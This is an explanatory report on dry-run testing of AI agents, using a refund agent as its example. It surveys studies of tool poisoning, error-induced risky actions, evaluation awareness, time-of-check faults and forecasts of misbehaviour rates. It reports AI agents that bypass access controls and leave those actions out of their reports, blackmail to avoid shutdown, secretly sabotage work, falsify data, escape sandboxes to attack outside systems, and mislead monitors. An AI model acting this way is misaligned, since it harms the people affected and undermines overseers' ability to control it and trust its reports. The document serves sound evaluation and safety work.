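When developers write all the data for a dry run, the data contains hostile text only if they add it. In another experiment, Saxton hid six instructions in an invented web page about rubbish collection, and four of them reached the agents as plain text. Attackers can also put instructions in a tool's description, which is known as tool poisoning. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, cites a study that found tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source MCP servers. A dry run can expose the agent to such text only if it uses the real tool descriptions.

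An agent can miss the later effects of its own tool calls. In *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test company with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 automated workflows on ServiceNow, a platform that businesses use to manage IT and other services. In one example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee who has the right security clearance, and it receives only success messages. But one workflow lowers the clearance of anyone with more than three items, and another then takes away the items that require the higher clearance. Agents completed up to seven times as many tasks when the researchers also gave them a record of every database change.

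A simulator is unlikely to reproduce these effects unless the developer gives it the rules. In *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (2026), language models had to predict every change an action would trigger. The overlap between predicted and actual changes was 38–51 out of 100 when the prompt included the business rules, and 7–12 when it did not. A shop that wants to know what else a refund changes could issue one in a working copy of its systems and compare the database before and after.

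### How agents react to errors and bad data

A simulator that always returns success and correct data also hides how the agent responds to errors. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks and introduced errors such as a missing file, a denied permission or an unavailable web page. Nobody tried to attack or mislead the agents. Most of the agents ran on GPT-5, and the rest on other models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic.

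In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with an error (65%), the agent took an action that the study rated medium or high risk, such as searching unrelated private files, bypassing access controls or contacting strangers. The agents left about half of these actions out of their final reports. When a rate limit prevented one agent from downloading a dataset, it searched for other ways to get the file, found the site owner's CV and email address, and sent the owner an unsolicited request.

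The 406 successful runs without errors included only one medium-risk action and two minor ones. A developer who tested these agents only with error-free tool responses would have had little reason to worry.

However, many of these agents had much more freedom than the refund agent. They could run any command on their computer, and in one test they could gain administrator rights without a password. A language model also did most of the grading, although it agreed with experts on 96.5% of the behaviours they checked. An agent with only three tools has fewer ways to cause harm, but if a refund fails, it might try a different amount, refund another item or promise the customer money that never arrives.

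A dry run can test these reactions without live tools because its wrapper can create the errors artificially, as Jha and colleagues did. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) also adds faults at the point where the agent calls a tool, because this gives the tester more control than breaking the tool itself. It concludes that using a larger model does not make an agent fault-tolerant, so a team that upgrades its agent's model should repeat these tests.

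False data can be harder for an agent to notice than an error message. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with three tools: a web search, a second model that summarised documents and a program that did calculations. The researchers took each tool's correct result and changed only the part that mattered, so search results might name a former German chancellor as the current one.

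When the false information was plausible, the agents repeated it in 68.0% of cases for web search, 40.1% for summaries and 35.5% for calculations. This is not always the agent's fault, since a search is meant to supply facts that the model lacks. But even on questions the models could answer correctly without a tool, the agents gave the false answer in 56.4%, 26.8% and 33.5% of cases, respectively. In a smaller search test with four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 33–40%.

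In some runs, the model's reasoning contained doubts about the false result or even included the right answer, but the agent still gave the user the false result without a warning. Instructions to verify results reduced the problem with all three tools and did little harm when the results were correct.

A tester can try this with the refund agent by having get_order list the mug at $45 when the customer wrote that it cost $25. A careful agent would ask about the difference or pass the case to a colleague. If the customer doesn't mention a price, the agent has nothing to compare the $45 price with, and the tester learns little from a $45 refund.

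Data can also be correct but incomplete. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) examined 15 scientific tools and found that many failures occurred when the service was working normally but gave access to only part of its data, for instance because it limited filtering or the number of results per page. Agents sometimes reported confident results based on this incomplete data. At the shop, get_order might return only the first ten items of a large order, and the agent might then tell the customer that they never bought a mug that was the eleventh item. A simulated order with two items would not reveal this fault.

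### Simulated customers

In many dry runs, a language model also plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people. Both groups played the customer in the same 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench and dealt with the same agent, based on GPT-5.2.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models made the tasks easier than people did. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users or humans than it did with people, but the researchers think this is because those models followed their role instructions poorly.

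Simulated customers are too helpful. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulated customers also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers at the start, while a person might say only that they need help with a return. When unhappy, people more often blamed the agent, while simulated customers tended to suggest another approach.

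The difference in success rates is a rough measure. It relies on τ-bench's database check, but people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check successful. The participants were also paid volunteers playing a role, and real customers may be even more difficult.

Better instructions may not make simulated customers more realistic overall. When the researchers told a model to behave more like the people in their data, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They recommend using simulated customers for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks.

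The shop could test the refund agent with old customer messages, such as "mug arrived smashed, want my money back", which gives no order number. These messages are realistic, but nobody is there to reply when the agent asks which order it was. A colleague could play the customer in a few of these cases.

### Changes between the review and the live run

Suppose a reviewer approves the log for order 1042 on Monday and the shop wants to pay the customer on Tuesday. The shop can have a program execute exactly the approved calls, or it can run the agent again with live tools.

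If a program executes the approved calls, the shop makes only calls that someone has read. But the agent based those calls on Monday's data. If a colleague refunded the mug on Monday evening, the approved call could refund it again. The calls may also contain details that the simulator invented, such as a refund number that the agent quoted in its email. And because the agent is no longer there to react if the payment fails, the program will still send the email announcing the refund unless the developer has programmed it to stop.

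If the agent runs again, it sees Tuesday's data and can respond to a failed payment, but it may not make the calls the reviewer approved. In Yagubyan's consistency experiment, final messages matched word for word in fewer than 5% of comparisons, even when the agents had called the same tools in the same order. So the customer will probably receive a different email from the one the reviewer read, and the amount or item could change too.

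#### Research on outdated checks

Computer scientists call the problem with Monday's data a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. A program checks a fact, the fact changes, and the program acts as if it were still true. In July 2026, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* found only two papers on this fault in agents.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 tasks that require at least two tool calls, in settings such as banking and travel. In 56 of them, a later call relied on information that could have changed since an earlier call. They tried three countermeasures:

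- Rewriting the user's request to discourage such plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of calls caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions, but only 14% of those the agent planned itself.
- Merging two calls into a single operation cut the average time between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three in place, the share of executed runs with the fault fell from 12% to 8%. Merging calls shortens the gap considerably, but only for pairs the monitor has identified as risky.

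In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten agents that operate a web browser on nine artificial cases and five real websites. Every agent failed with at least one type of change to the page. In one case, the agent has to buy a ticket if it costs $600 or less. The agent sees a price of $500, but the price rises to $700 before the agent clicks. Their remedy monitors the page while the agent is planning and checks for relevant changes just before the click. If it finds any, it cancels the action and alerts the user. This shortens the period in which a change can go unnoticed from seconds to about a tenth of a second.

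In both studies, the agent acts within roughly a few seconds of its check. A shop that reviews its logs may wait hours or days before acting, which leaves much more time for an order to change.

#### Attaching conditions to an approved call

The shop can reduce this risk by saving each approved call together with the facts that it depends on:

```
issue_refund(1042, mug, 25)
  only if: the mug's price is still $25
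           nobody has refunded the mug
```

If either condition fails, the program stops and returns the case to the reviewer. Ideally, the payment system checks the conditions and issues the refund in a single operation. Otherwise, a colleague could refund the mug between the check and the payment. The call also needs a fixed identifier that the payment system recognises, so that a retry after a lost connection does not issue a second refund.

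A call can also act on the wrong target if it identifies the target by position. Althoubi compared several ways for an agent to edit a code file. Some edits gave the numbers of the lines to replace, while others quoted the old text. After the file had shifted by one line, 99.1% of the edits by line number changed the wrong lines without raising an error. Edits that required an exact match with the old text never changed the wrong place; they failed with an error if they found no match. For the same reason, an approved refund should name the mug and not "item 2", which could be the kettle if the order system sorts the items differently on Tuesday.

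Executing the approved calls with conditions works well for the broken mug, where the agent makes one payment and sends one email. It works less well for a long case where each step depends on a real response. In a long case, the agent has to run again, and a program can compare each live call with the approved log before allowing it. The program could accept new wording in a search but hold back any payment whose item or amount differs from the approved one. If the customer's card has expired, the agent can write a different email, and a person can read it before the shop sends it.

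## Do agents act differently when they can tell that the tools are simulated?

Some agents act differently when they can tell that the tools are simulated. An agent may follow the rules because it suspects someone is watching, or break them because it has concluded that nothing in the test is real. In both cases, its calls in a dry run would differ from those in production, even if the simulator answered every call correctly. Researchers use the term evaluation awareness for a model's recognition that it is in a test, whether or not the model mentions it.

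### What gives a dry run away

Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, put agents in charge of life support in a simulated lunar base. In early trials, the agents worked out that the base was a simulation. In their reports, they cited equipment readings of zero (the plant had never run), placeholder names for the crew, and two readings in the same shift with the same timestamp. One agent recognised the simulator from its sensor names and reporting style. Another opened files outside its workspace and found material labelled as part of a test.

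The wording of a request can also be a cue. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, asked models whether they were in a test or dealing with a real user. The models answered "test" more often when the request contained text in the style of AI researchers, with technical terms and citations, than when it contained plain text. Some models gave "textbook comprehensiveness" as a reason for suspicion.

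The test scenario itself can look staged. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) found that models controlling a robot often suspected a test when they met a hazard straight away, so Alt put one or two harmless tasks before the hazard.

A refund test can contain the same kinds of cue:

| Cue | Example in the refund test | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder text | The reply to issue_refund contains "dryRun": true. | Return a realistic result. |
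| Invented-looking data | The customer is called Test User and lives at 1 Example Street. | Copy the style of real records. |
| Tidy writing | The customer gives the order number, item and fault in perfect sentences. | Use old customer messages. |
| Odd times | Every order has the same date and time. | Use realistic dates and a running clock. |
| Writes that leave no trace | get_order still shows the mug as unrefunded after a refund. | Use a simulator that stores writes. |
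| A staged case | The first message demands $500 for a $25 mug. | Mix hard cases with ordinary ones. |

Fixing one cue that the tools are simulated can create another. Habdank replaced the frozen clock with one that moves forward slightly at each tool call. In a different simulation, described in *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), agents noticed a clock that worked this way. One agent calculated that each check for messages moved the clock forward by about five seconds.

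### Noticing a test, saying so and acting on it

A model can register that a prompt looks like a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the activations, or the numbers a model computes as it reads, of six models. In every model, a simple classifier trained on these numbers could tell test prompts from deployment prompts, with a score (AUROC) above 0.7 at the best layer. Given a random prompt of each kind, the classifier would rank the two correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the information is present in the model, but not that it affects what the model does.

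Testers who read only an agent's reports can miss signs that it suspects a simulation. After Habdank corrected the cues in the lunar base, no agent claimed in its reports to be in a simulation in any of 672 runs. But some models also returned their reasoning, and xAI's Grok 4.7 used words such as "simulation" there in 54 of 72 runs (75%), even before the test had presented any difficulty. Other models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, returned no reasoning, so their reports are very weak evidence that they suspected nothing.

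Searching for such words can also exaggerate how often agents suspect a test. Taraz and colleagues simulated a company's chat workspace in which AI agents divided up work on behalf of employees. A language model listed 3,768 sentences that seemed to show awareness of a test, but the agents treated the situation as artificial in only 38% of them. In most of the others, the agents were correctly describing themselves as software that starts running when a message arrives. A search might also count a refund agent's statement that it should "test" whether an order number is valid.

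After removing false alarms, Taraz and colleagues found that 90 of 350 agents (26%) suspected that the people, data or situation were made up. Another 38 noticed only that the environment, usually its clock, was simulated. Two DeepSeek models accounted for 71 of the 90 cases, and each suspected a test in about 70% of its runs.

Suspicion had no clear effect on behaviour in that experiment. Two of the five agents in each run knew that their employee privately wanted to avoid a colleague, and had to explain their choice of task when asked. Among the agents that suspected a test, 34 of 41 (83%) gave false or misleading reasons, compared with 66 of 89 (74%) among those that showed no suspicion. Most of the gap arose because the DeepSeek models suspected tests more often and also misled others more often. The data rule out a large effect of suspicion, but there could still be a modest one.

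In Habdank's experiment, Grok 4.7 received outside messages urging it to abandon its duty to protect the crew. It endangered the crew in all six runs where its instructions presented the messages as its own assignment, and in none of the six where they attributed the messages to a peer. In five of the six runs in each group, the agent had called the base a simulation beforehand. The stated source of the messages affected the agent's behavior, but calling the base a simulation did not make it act more safely.

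### Better behaviour in a suspected test

The best-known evidence that models behave better when they suspect a test comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, meaning harmful actions that an agent chooses for its own ends. In one scenario, the agent could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Opus 4 AI Blackmail Behavior Varies by Deployment Scenario* (2025) reports Anthropic's announcement that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it called the scenario real and 6.5% of those where it called it a test.

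This is a large difference, but it does not prove that the belief caused the behaviour. The researchers grouped runs by what the model said about the scenario, and did not assign the belief at random. In runs where the model was already inclined towards blackmail, it may also have been more inclined to treat the scenario as real.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to change the belief directly by stating in the prompt that the email account was live. It used the same blackmail scenario with a specially trained version of a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B. The model used blackmail in 13 of 120 runs without any statement about whether the scenario was real, and in 8, 13 or 20 of 120 runs with the statement, depending on where it appeared. But the model had voiced suspicion in only 5 of 120 runs without the statement, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen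 with a model that often suspects a test.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the 2025 study, also found no clear effect. The researchers gave agents a research task that they had reason to object to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion of a test, and in 4 of the 8 in which it did not. The researchers note that such small numbers are weak evidence either way. In *Instrumental Choices* (2026), by contrast, agents that showed clear signs of suspicion usually refused the task or completed it safely.

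Part of the disagreement may come from what the model thinks the test is for. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, separated two kinds of suspicion in Qwen3-32B's reasoning as it answered safety-test requests. When the model thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it thought the user was testing its limits. To check whether the reasoning influenced the answer, they inserted opening sentences expressing one suspicion or the other into runs that had shown no suspicion. Ten of the 11 openings moved compliance in the expected direction.

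A refund agent's behavior could likewise depend on what it thinks is being tested. Suppose a customer asks for an $85 refund and insists on getting it immediately. An agent that suspects a test of the rule requiring approval for refunds over $50 would ask a colleague for approval. If it suspects a test of whether it can complete a refund, it might just issue the money. Counting the runs that contain the word "test" would not distinguish between these two cases.

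Baek and colleagues suggest that models may also misbehave in tests because they infer that researchers hope to see something interesting. Models told they were in deployment still judged the situation to be a test 15–55% of the time. If models misbehaved only when they felt unobserved, this suspicion should have stopped them. But those figures also mean that the models often accepted that they were in deployment, and the misbehaviour could come from those cases. Baek and colleagues also admit that a scheming model might not act on every cue it detects. Still, a model that misbehaves in a staged test would not always do the same in deployment.

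### Worse behaviour when nothing seems real

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained access to real outside systems during security exercises. The models had been wrongly told that they had no internet access. To study this behaviour, Anthropic built simulated versions of the exercise that the agent could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. A language model, called an auditor, created the simulated environment and responded to the agent's tool calls.

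Anthropic ran 150 simulations for each model and counted those with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into another organisation's system. Claude Mythos 5, which was involved in the most serious incident, took such an action in 82% of its runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%.

In all of these harmful runs, the model had said that something about the situation was fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it treated the computer systems as real but the people or organisations it met as bots or actors. The newer models concluded less often that they were in a simulation, and when they did, they were less likely to go on to do serious harm.

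Anthropic gives several reasons not to read these percentages as rates for ordinary use. The models were right that the environment was simulated, and they may have recognised this from messages that sounded like a language model's writing. The auditor was also trying to provoke misbehaviour, which probably raised the rates above those of a fixed test. Nobody knows how often a real task would combine an impossible goal with unclear permission.

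In the tests, models also tried to get past the limits of their environment outside security exercises. In simulated software and data work, Mythos 5 did so in 59% of runs, compared with 15% for Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1.

A model that correctly recognizes a simulation can still be concerning. Anthropic suspects that training in many simulated environments may incline its models to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. In the real incidents, Mythos 5 wrongly made that assumption. If a refund agent pays $85 without approval because "this is only test data", it might later make the same assumption about a real customer named Test.

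### Editing the evidence

The simulated runs cannot show whether a model's belief that it was in a simulation caused the harm. To investigate this, Anthropic used resampling on transcripts from the real incidents. Resampling means restarting a model from a chosen point in an earlier transcript, often after editing what the model had seen.

For Mythos 5, the researchers added signs that the internet it had reached was real. Just before the model's most serious decision, these signs raised the share of continuations that mentioned the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model went ahead in about 45% of continuations with or without them. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from taking the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of continuations.

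Claude Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. More evidence of reality therefore made little difference, while evidence that it lacked permission made a large one:

| Edit to the transcript | Only read data | Changed data, scanned the system or tried to get past a login |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% |
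| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| A notice that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

A third model, used only for research inside Anthropic, did act differently depending on whether the target seemed real. In the original incident, it stopped after recognising a real company's name. When the researchers restarted it from that point, it stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of continuations, so the original outcome may have been lucky. It never stopped when they replaced the company's name with an invented one. When they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, it always stopped.

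So the stated belief seems to have guided one model's actions, while for Mythos 5 it may have been partly an excuse. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the results to have come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. Something about the longer context, perhaps the course of action it had already chosen, affected how it interpreted the same information.

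A further experiment supports this. The researchers reminded Mythos 5 that it could only interact with the systems named in its task. It stopped in 90% of continuations when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three steps since the reminder. A dry run of a refund agent should therefore include some long conversations, in which the agent reads the $50 rule at the start and has to apply it many steps later. The broken-mug case takes three calls and would not reveal this weakness.

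Resampling also has limits. A language model simulated the tool results in the longer continuations, and those results may have contained new cues that the tools were simulated. The models started from transcripts that already contained harmful actions, which may have made them more likely to take further harmful actions.

### A monitor that the reasoning misled

A model's stated belief that everything is simulated can also mislead a reviewer. Anthropic gave the incident transcripts to a monitor, a language model that reads an agent's records and flags dangerous actions. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which led it to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about 50% after Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the messages, tool calls and tool results.

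Another incident shows the drawback of hiding the reasoning from the monitor. The monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had noticed the harm and described it in its reasoning. The tool calls and results alone did not trigger an alarm, possibly because they did not clearly show that anyone had been harmed.

A tester can use both the calls and the reasoning by having one reviewer judge the calls first, without seeing the reasoning, and a second reviewer check the reasoning for anything the calls don't show. The second reviewer should be able to add a warning but not cancel one. If the log shows that the agent issued an $85 refund without approval, the agent should still fail the test even if it explains that the customer was imaginary.

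### Making the test harder to recognise

Better simulators remove many of the cues that tools are simulated. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), the harmful tools seem real to the agent, but they only record each call and change local data. Language models checked each environment for anything that might reveal the test, and the researchers discarded every run in which the agent expressed suspicion in its private notes.

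Discarding suspicious runs leaves a sample that is closer to production, but it misses runs in which the agent suspected a test and did not say so. It can also leave very little data. With the DeepSeek models in Taraz and colleagues' experiment, a tester would have thrown out about 70% of the individual agents' records. Reporting results for both the suspicious runs and the rest is better, since a difference between them may be informative.

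It is also hard to predict which cases will make an agent suspicious. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) varied the activities and motives in its test scenarios and found no clear pattern in when a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned testing. Telling the agent that the tools are real is a poor substitute for a convincing simulator, since many of the models in Baek and colleagues' study still suspected a test after being told that they were deployed.

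Testers can use real past cases instead of inventing context. Anthropic restarted its newer models just before the harmful decisions in the incident transcripts and looked at what they did next. At the decision point in Mythos 5's transcript, Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of attempts, Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Opus 5 in all of them. But at a similar point in the internal research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never held back. A tester who had used only the first transcript would have greatly overestimated how often Opus 5 holds back.

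The shop could do the same with a past refund by giving the agent the real messages and order data up to the point of payment, then recording its next call without executing it. Once the agent departs from the original case, a simulator has to supply the tool results. The earlier steps may also have come from another model, whose habits could influence the agent being tested.

The shop can also measure whether the cues matter by running the same 50 cases once with realistic data and once with obvious signs of a test, such as `"dryRun": true` and a customer named Test User. Suppose the agent pays more than $50 without approval in 9 of the realistic runs and 1 of the obvious ones. The realistic version is the better guide to production, and the agent probably follows the rule partly because it recognises a test. If the results are similar, these cues probably don't have a large effect, but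 the agent might still suspect a test in both versions and act differently because of it.

### What a clean result proves

The overall result of a dry run mixes runs in which the agent suspected a test with runs in which it did not:

measured rate = s × (rate with suspicion) + (1 − s) × (rate without suspicion)

Here s is the share of runs in which the agent suspected a test. Take the rates from Anthropic's 2025 study and suppose that the model suspected a test in 80% of runs. The tester would measure a blackmail rate of about 16%:

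0.8 × 6.5% + 0.2 × 55.1% ≈ 16%

The rate in production would be 55.1% if the model never suspected a test there and if its belief caused the difference. If a model behaves worse when it suspects a simulation, the dry run would instead overstate the risk. A tester cannot correct for either error without knowing s, and a model's stated suspicions give only a rough estimate of s.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that a leading model voiced suspicion of being tested so often that an outside evaluator considered its own tests unreliable and declined to give a verdict on the model's alignment.

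A clean dry run does show that the agent can do the job. If it refunds the mug and not the kettle, pays $25, and asks for approval before paying $85, it has understood the order and the rule, even if it suspected that the tools were simulated. Suspicion might make an agent more careful, but it doesn't help the agent find a missing price or understand a confusing tool description. A dry run is therefore a more reliable test of whether the agent can handle refunds than of whether it will keep to the $50 rule when it has a reason to break it.

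The strongest evidence of changed behaviour comes from extreme scenarios, such as blackmail and security exercises. An ordinary refund gives the agent much less reason to behave differently. The shop should worry most about cases in which a rule prevents the agent from finishing its task, such as when a customer wants $85 at once and no colleague is available to approve it. If the agent passes fifty such cases but mentions a test in forty of them, the shop has at most ten runs in which the agent didn't suspect a test, and possibly fewer, because it may have suspected one without saying so.

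## Can a dry run predict how often an agent will misbehave after release?

A dry run can roughly predict how often an agent will make fairly common mistakes, if the test cases resemble real ones and the simulated tools respond as real ones would. It reveals little about rare failures unless the tester runs a great many cases. OpenAI has compared such forecasts with how its models behaved after release, though mostly for chatbots.

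### How much a clean set of runs rules out

Suppose the refund agent handles n cases without a mistake, and each case has the same chance p of going wrong, independently of the others. The chance of a clean set is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

So 300 clean runs still allow a failure rate of 1%. If the shop pays 1,000 refunds a week, that would mean ten wrong refunds a week. Ruling out rare faults takes far more runs:

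| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 0.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's Astra model, describes a simulated research task that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave the model. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). A test of 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of missing this. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, so 100 runs were enough to reveal the problem.

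Even a high success rate can mean frequent failures when an agent repeats a task. Testers measure this with pass^k, the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. If the refund agent handles a case correctly 95% of the time, the chance that it does so eight times running is only 66%:

0.95^8 ≈ 0.66

This calculation doesn't work with an average over different cases. An agent that always succeeds on 95 cases and always fails on five others also averages 95%, but its pass^8 is still 95%. The tester therefore has to keep the results for each case separate.

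### Which cases the figures cover

The 3/n rule applies only to independent runs, and repeats of one case are not independent evidence about other cases. The shop's 500 logs come from fifty cases run ten times each. If all 500 are clean, the upper bound on the failure rate for those fifty cases is about 0.6%. But some faults appear only in certain cases. For example, the agent might always choose the wrong item when an order contains two mugs. If none of the fifty orders does, repeating them can't reveal the fault. For faults like this, the shop has only fifty independent observations, and the bound for new customers is about 6%. Running 500 different cases once each would be more useful for forecasting the failure rate.

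Small changes to a test case can also change the rate of misbehavior a great deal. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated security exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. According to OpenAI, Astra took malicious actions, such as attacking outside software projects, in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Neither figure shows how often Astra would do this in ordinary work, because that depends on how often users set such tasks and how they word them.

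### Replaying past conversations with a new model

Past conversations are a natural source of representative cases. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this approach at OpenAI. Their method has six steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model.
2. Cut each one after a message from the user and discard the rest.
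3. Have the new model write the next response.
4. Search these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour and write a grading prompt for each kind worth tracking.
5. Have a language model grade the responses. The share that it flags is the forecast.
6. After release, grade real conversations with the same prompts and compare the rates.

If the shop did this with last month's support conversations and the new refund agent tried to refund the wrong item in 3 of 10,000 cases, the forecast would be 0.03%.

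The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The researchers left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with file attachments. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

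Most of the forecasts were retrospective, but those for GPT-5.4 were a stricter test. The team registered its hypotheses and first forecasts before the model's release. It revised the forecasts after the release, once it had improved the simulation, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI usually tests models on difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The results do not resemble real rates. GPT-5.4, for example, broke the harassment rules on 21% of these prompts but in about 0.06% of real responses. Such a test might still show whether a new model is better or worse than the last one, so Williams and colleagues used it as a baseline.

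Only 13 comparable cases involved a kind of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. Simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses were on extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the test predicted no change. With smaller changes included, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

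The forecast rates also correlated strongly with the real ones (0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs). But real rates ranged from about 1 to several hundred per 100,000 responses, so forecasts can correlate strongly just by separating common misbehaviour from rare misbehaviour. The median error is more informative. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), puts it at a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7.

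#### The failed hypothesis

The team also predicted that simulation would beat a very simple forecast for GPT-5.4, which is that every rate stays the same as for the previous model, GPT-5.2. It did not. To compare the forecasts, the researchers used this score, where lower is better:

loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

Here N is the number of real responses in the sample, K is the number the grader flagged, and p is the forecast rate. A forecast gets a high loss if it gave the observed count a low probability. Simulation had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average loss was slightly higher (p-value 0.66).

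A few common behaviours had a large effect on the average. These are some of the rates per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, simulated forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Stating facts the model believes are false | 268 | 127 | 322 |
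| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Simulation gave a very accurate forecast of how often the model would lie about tools, where assuming no change would have been badly wrong. It also predicted that the model would state false facts half as often, but the rate rose. If false facts were excluded, simulation would have had a lower average loss than assuming no change.

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Here too, simulation predicted a sharp fall, but the rate rose to 21 times the forecast.

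Simulation did better where the model's behaviour had changed more. It was closer than the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is somewhat reassuring, since big changes matter most to a release decision, but a tester doesn't know in advance which rates will change that much.

For 6 of 9 kinds of forbidden content, simulation predicted the real rates more accurately than estimates from the difficult prompts did (p-value 0.047). The researchers do not treat this result as confirmed, because they corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the real rates.

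### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from production, or because people bring different conversations to the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also running GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after its release. Call this a replay. The error then splits into two factors:

forecast / real rate = (forecast / replay) × (replay / real rate)

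The forecast and the replay use the same model and simulated environment, so the ratio between them shows the effect of the different conversations. Any gap between the replay and the real rate, beyond random variation, comes from the environment, because the model and conversations are the same in both.

Suppose a new refund agent refunds the wrong item in 40 of every 10,000 real cases. A dry run on older conversations forecast 30, and replaying the real cases with simulated tools gives 20. Using older conversations therefore raised the rate by a factor of 1.5 (30/20), while simulating the tools halved it (20/40). The forecast is 0.75 times the real rate (1.5 × 0.5), which looks quite good only because the two errors partly cancelled. The researchers found that this sometimes happened.

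The environment caused the largest errors in their study, including most of the error for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect this was mainly because they generated the simulated responses with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT, a mismatch they have since fixed. Tool results are harder to reproduce, because a web search or a file may no longer return what it did during the original conversation.

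The choice of conversations still matters. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions during this time, so changes in the conversations may not be the only cause. The researchers suggest using the most recent conversations available.

A tester can check the environment before release by running the current model on its own past conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports such a check for ChatGPT, with a median error of a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for dishonesty and similar behaviour. To predict what would change, OpenAI compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that errors affecting both would largely cancel.

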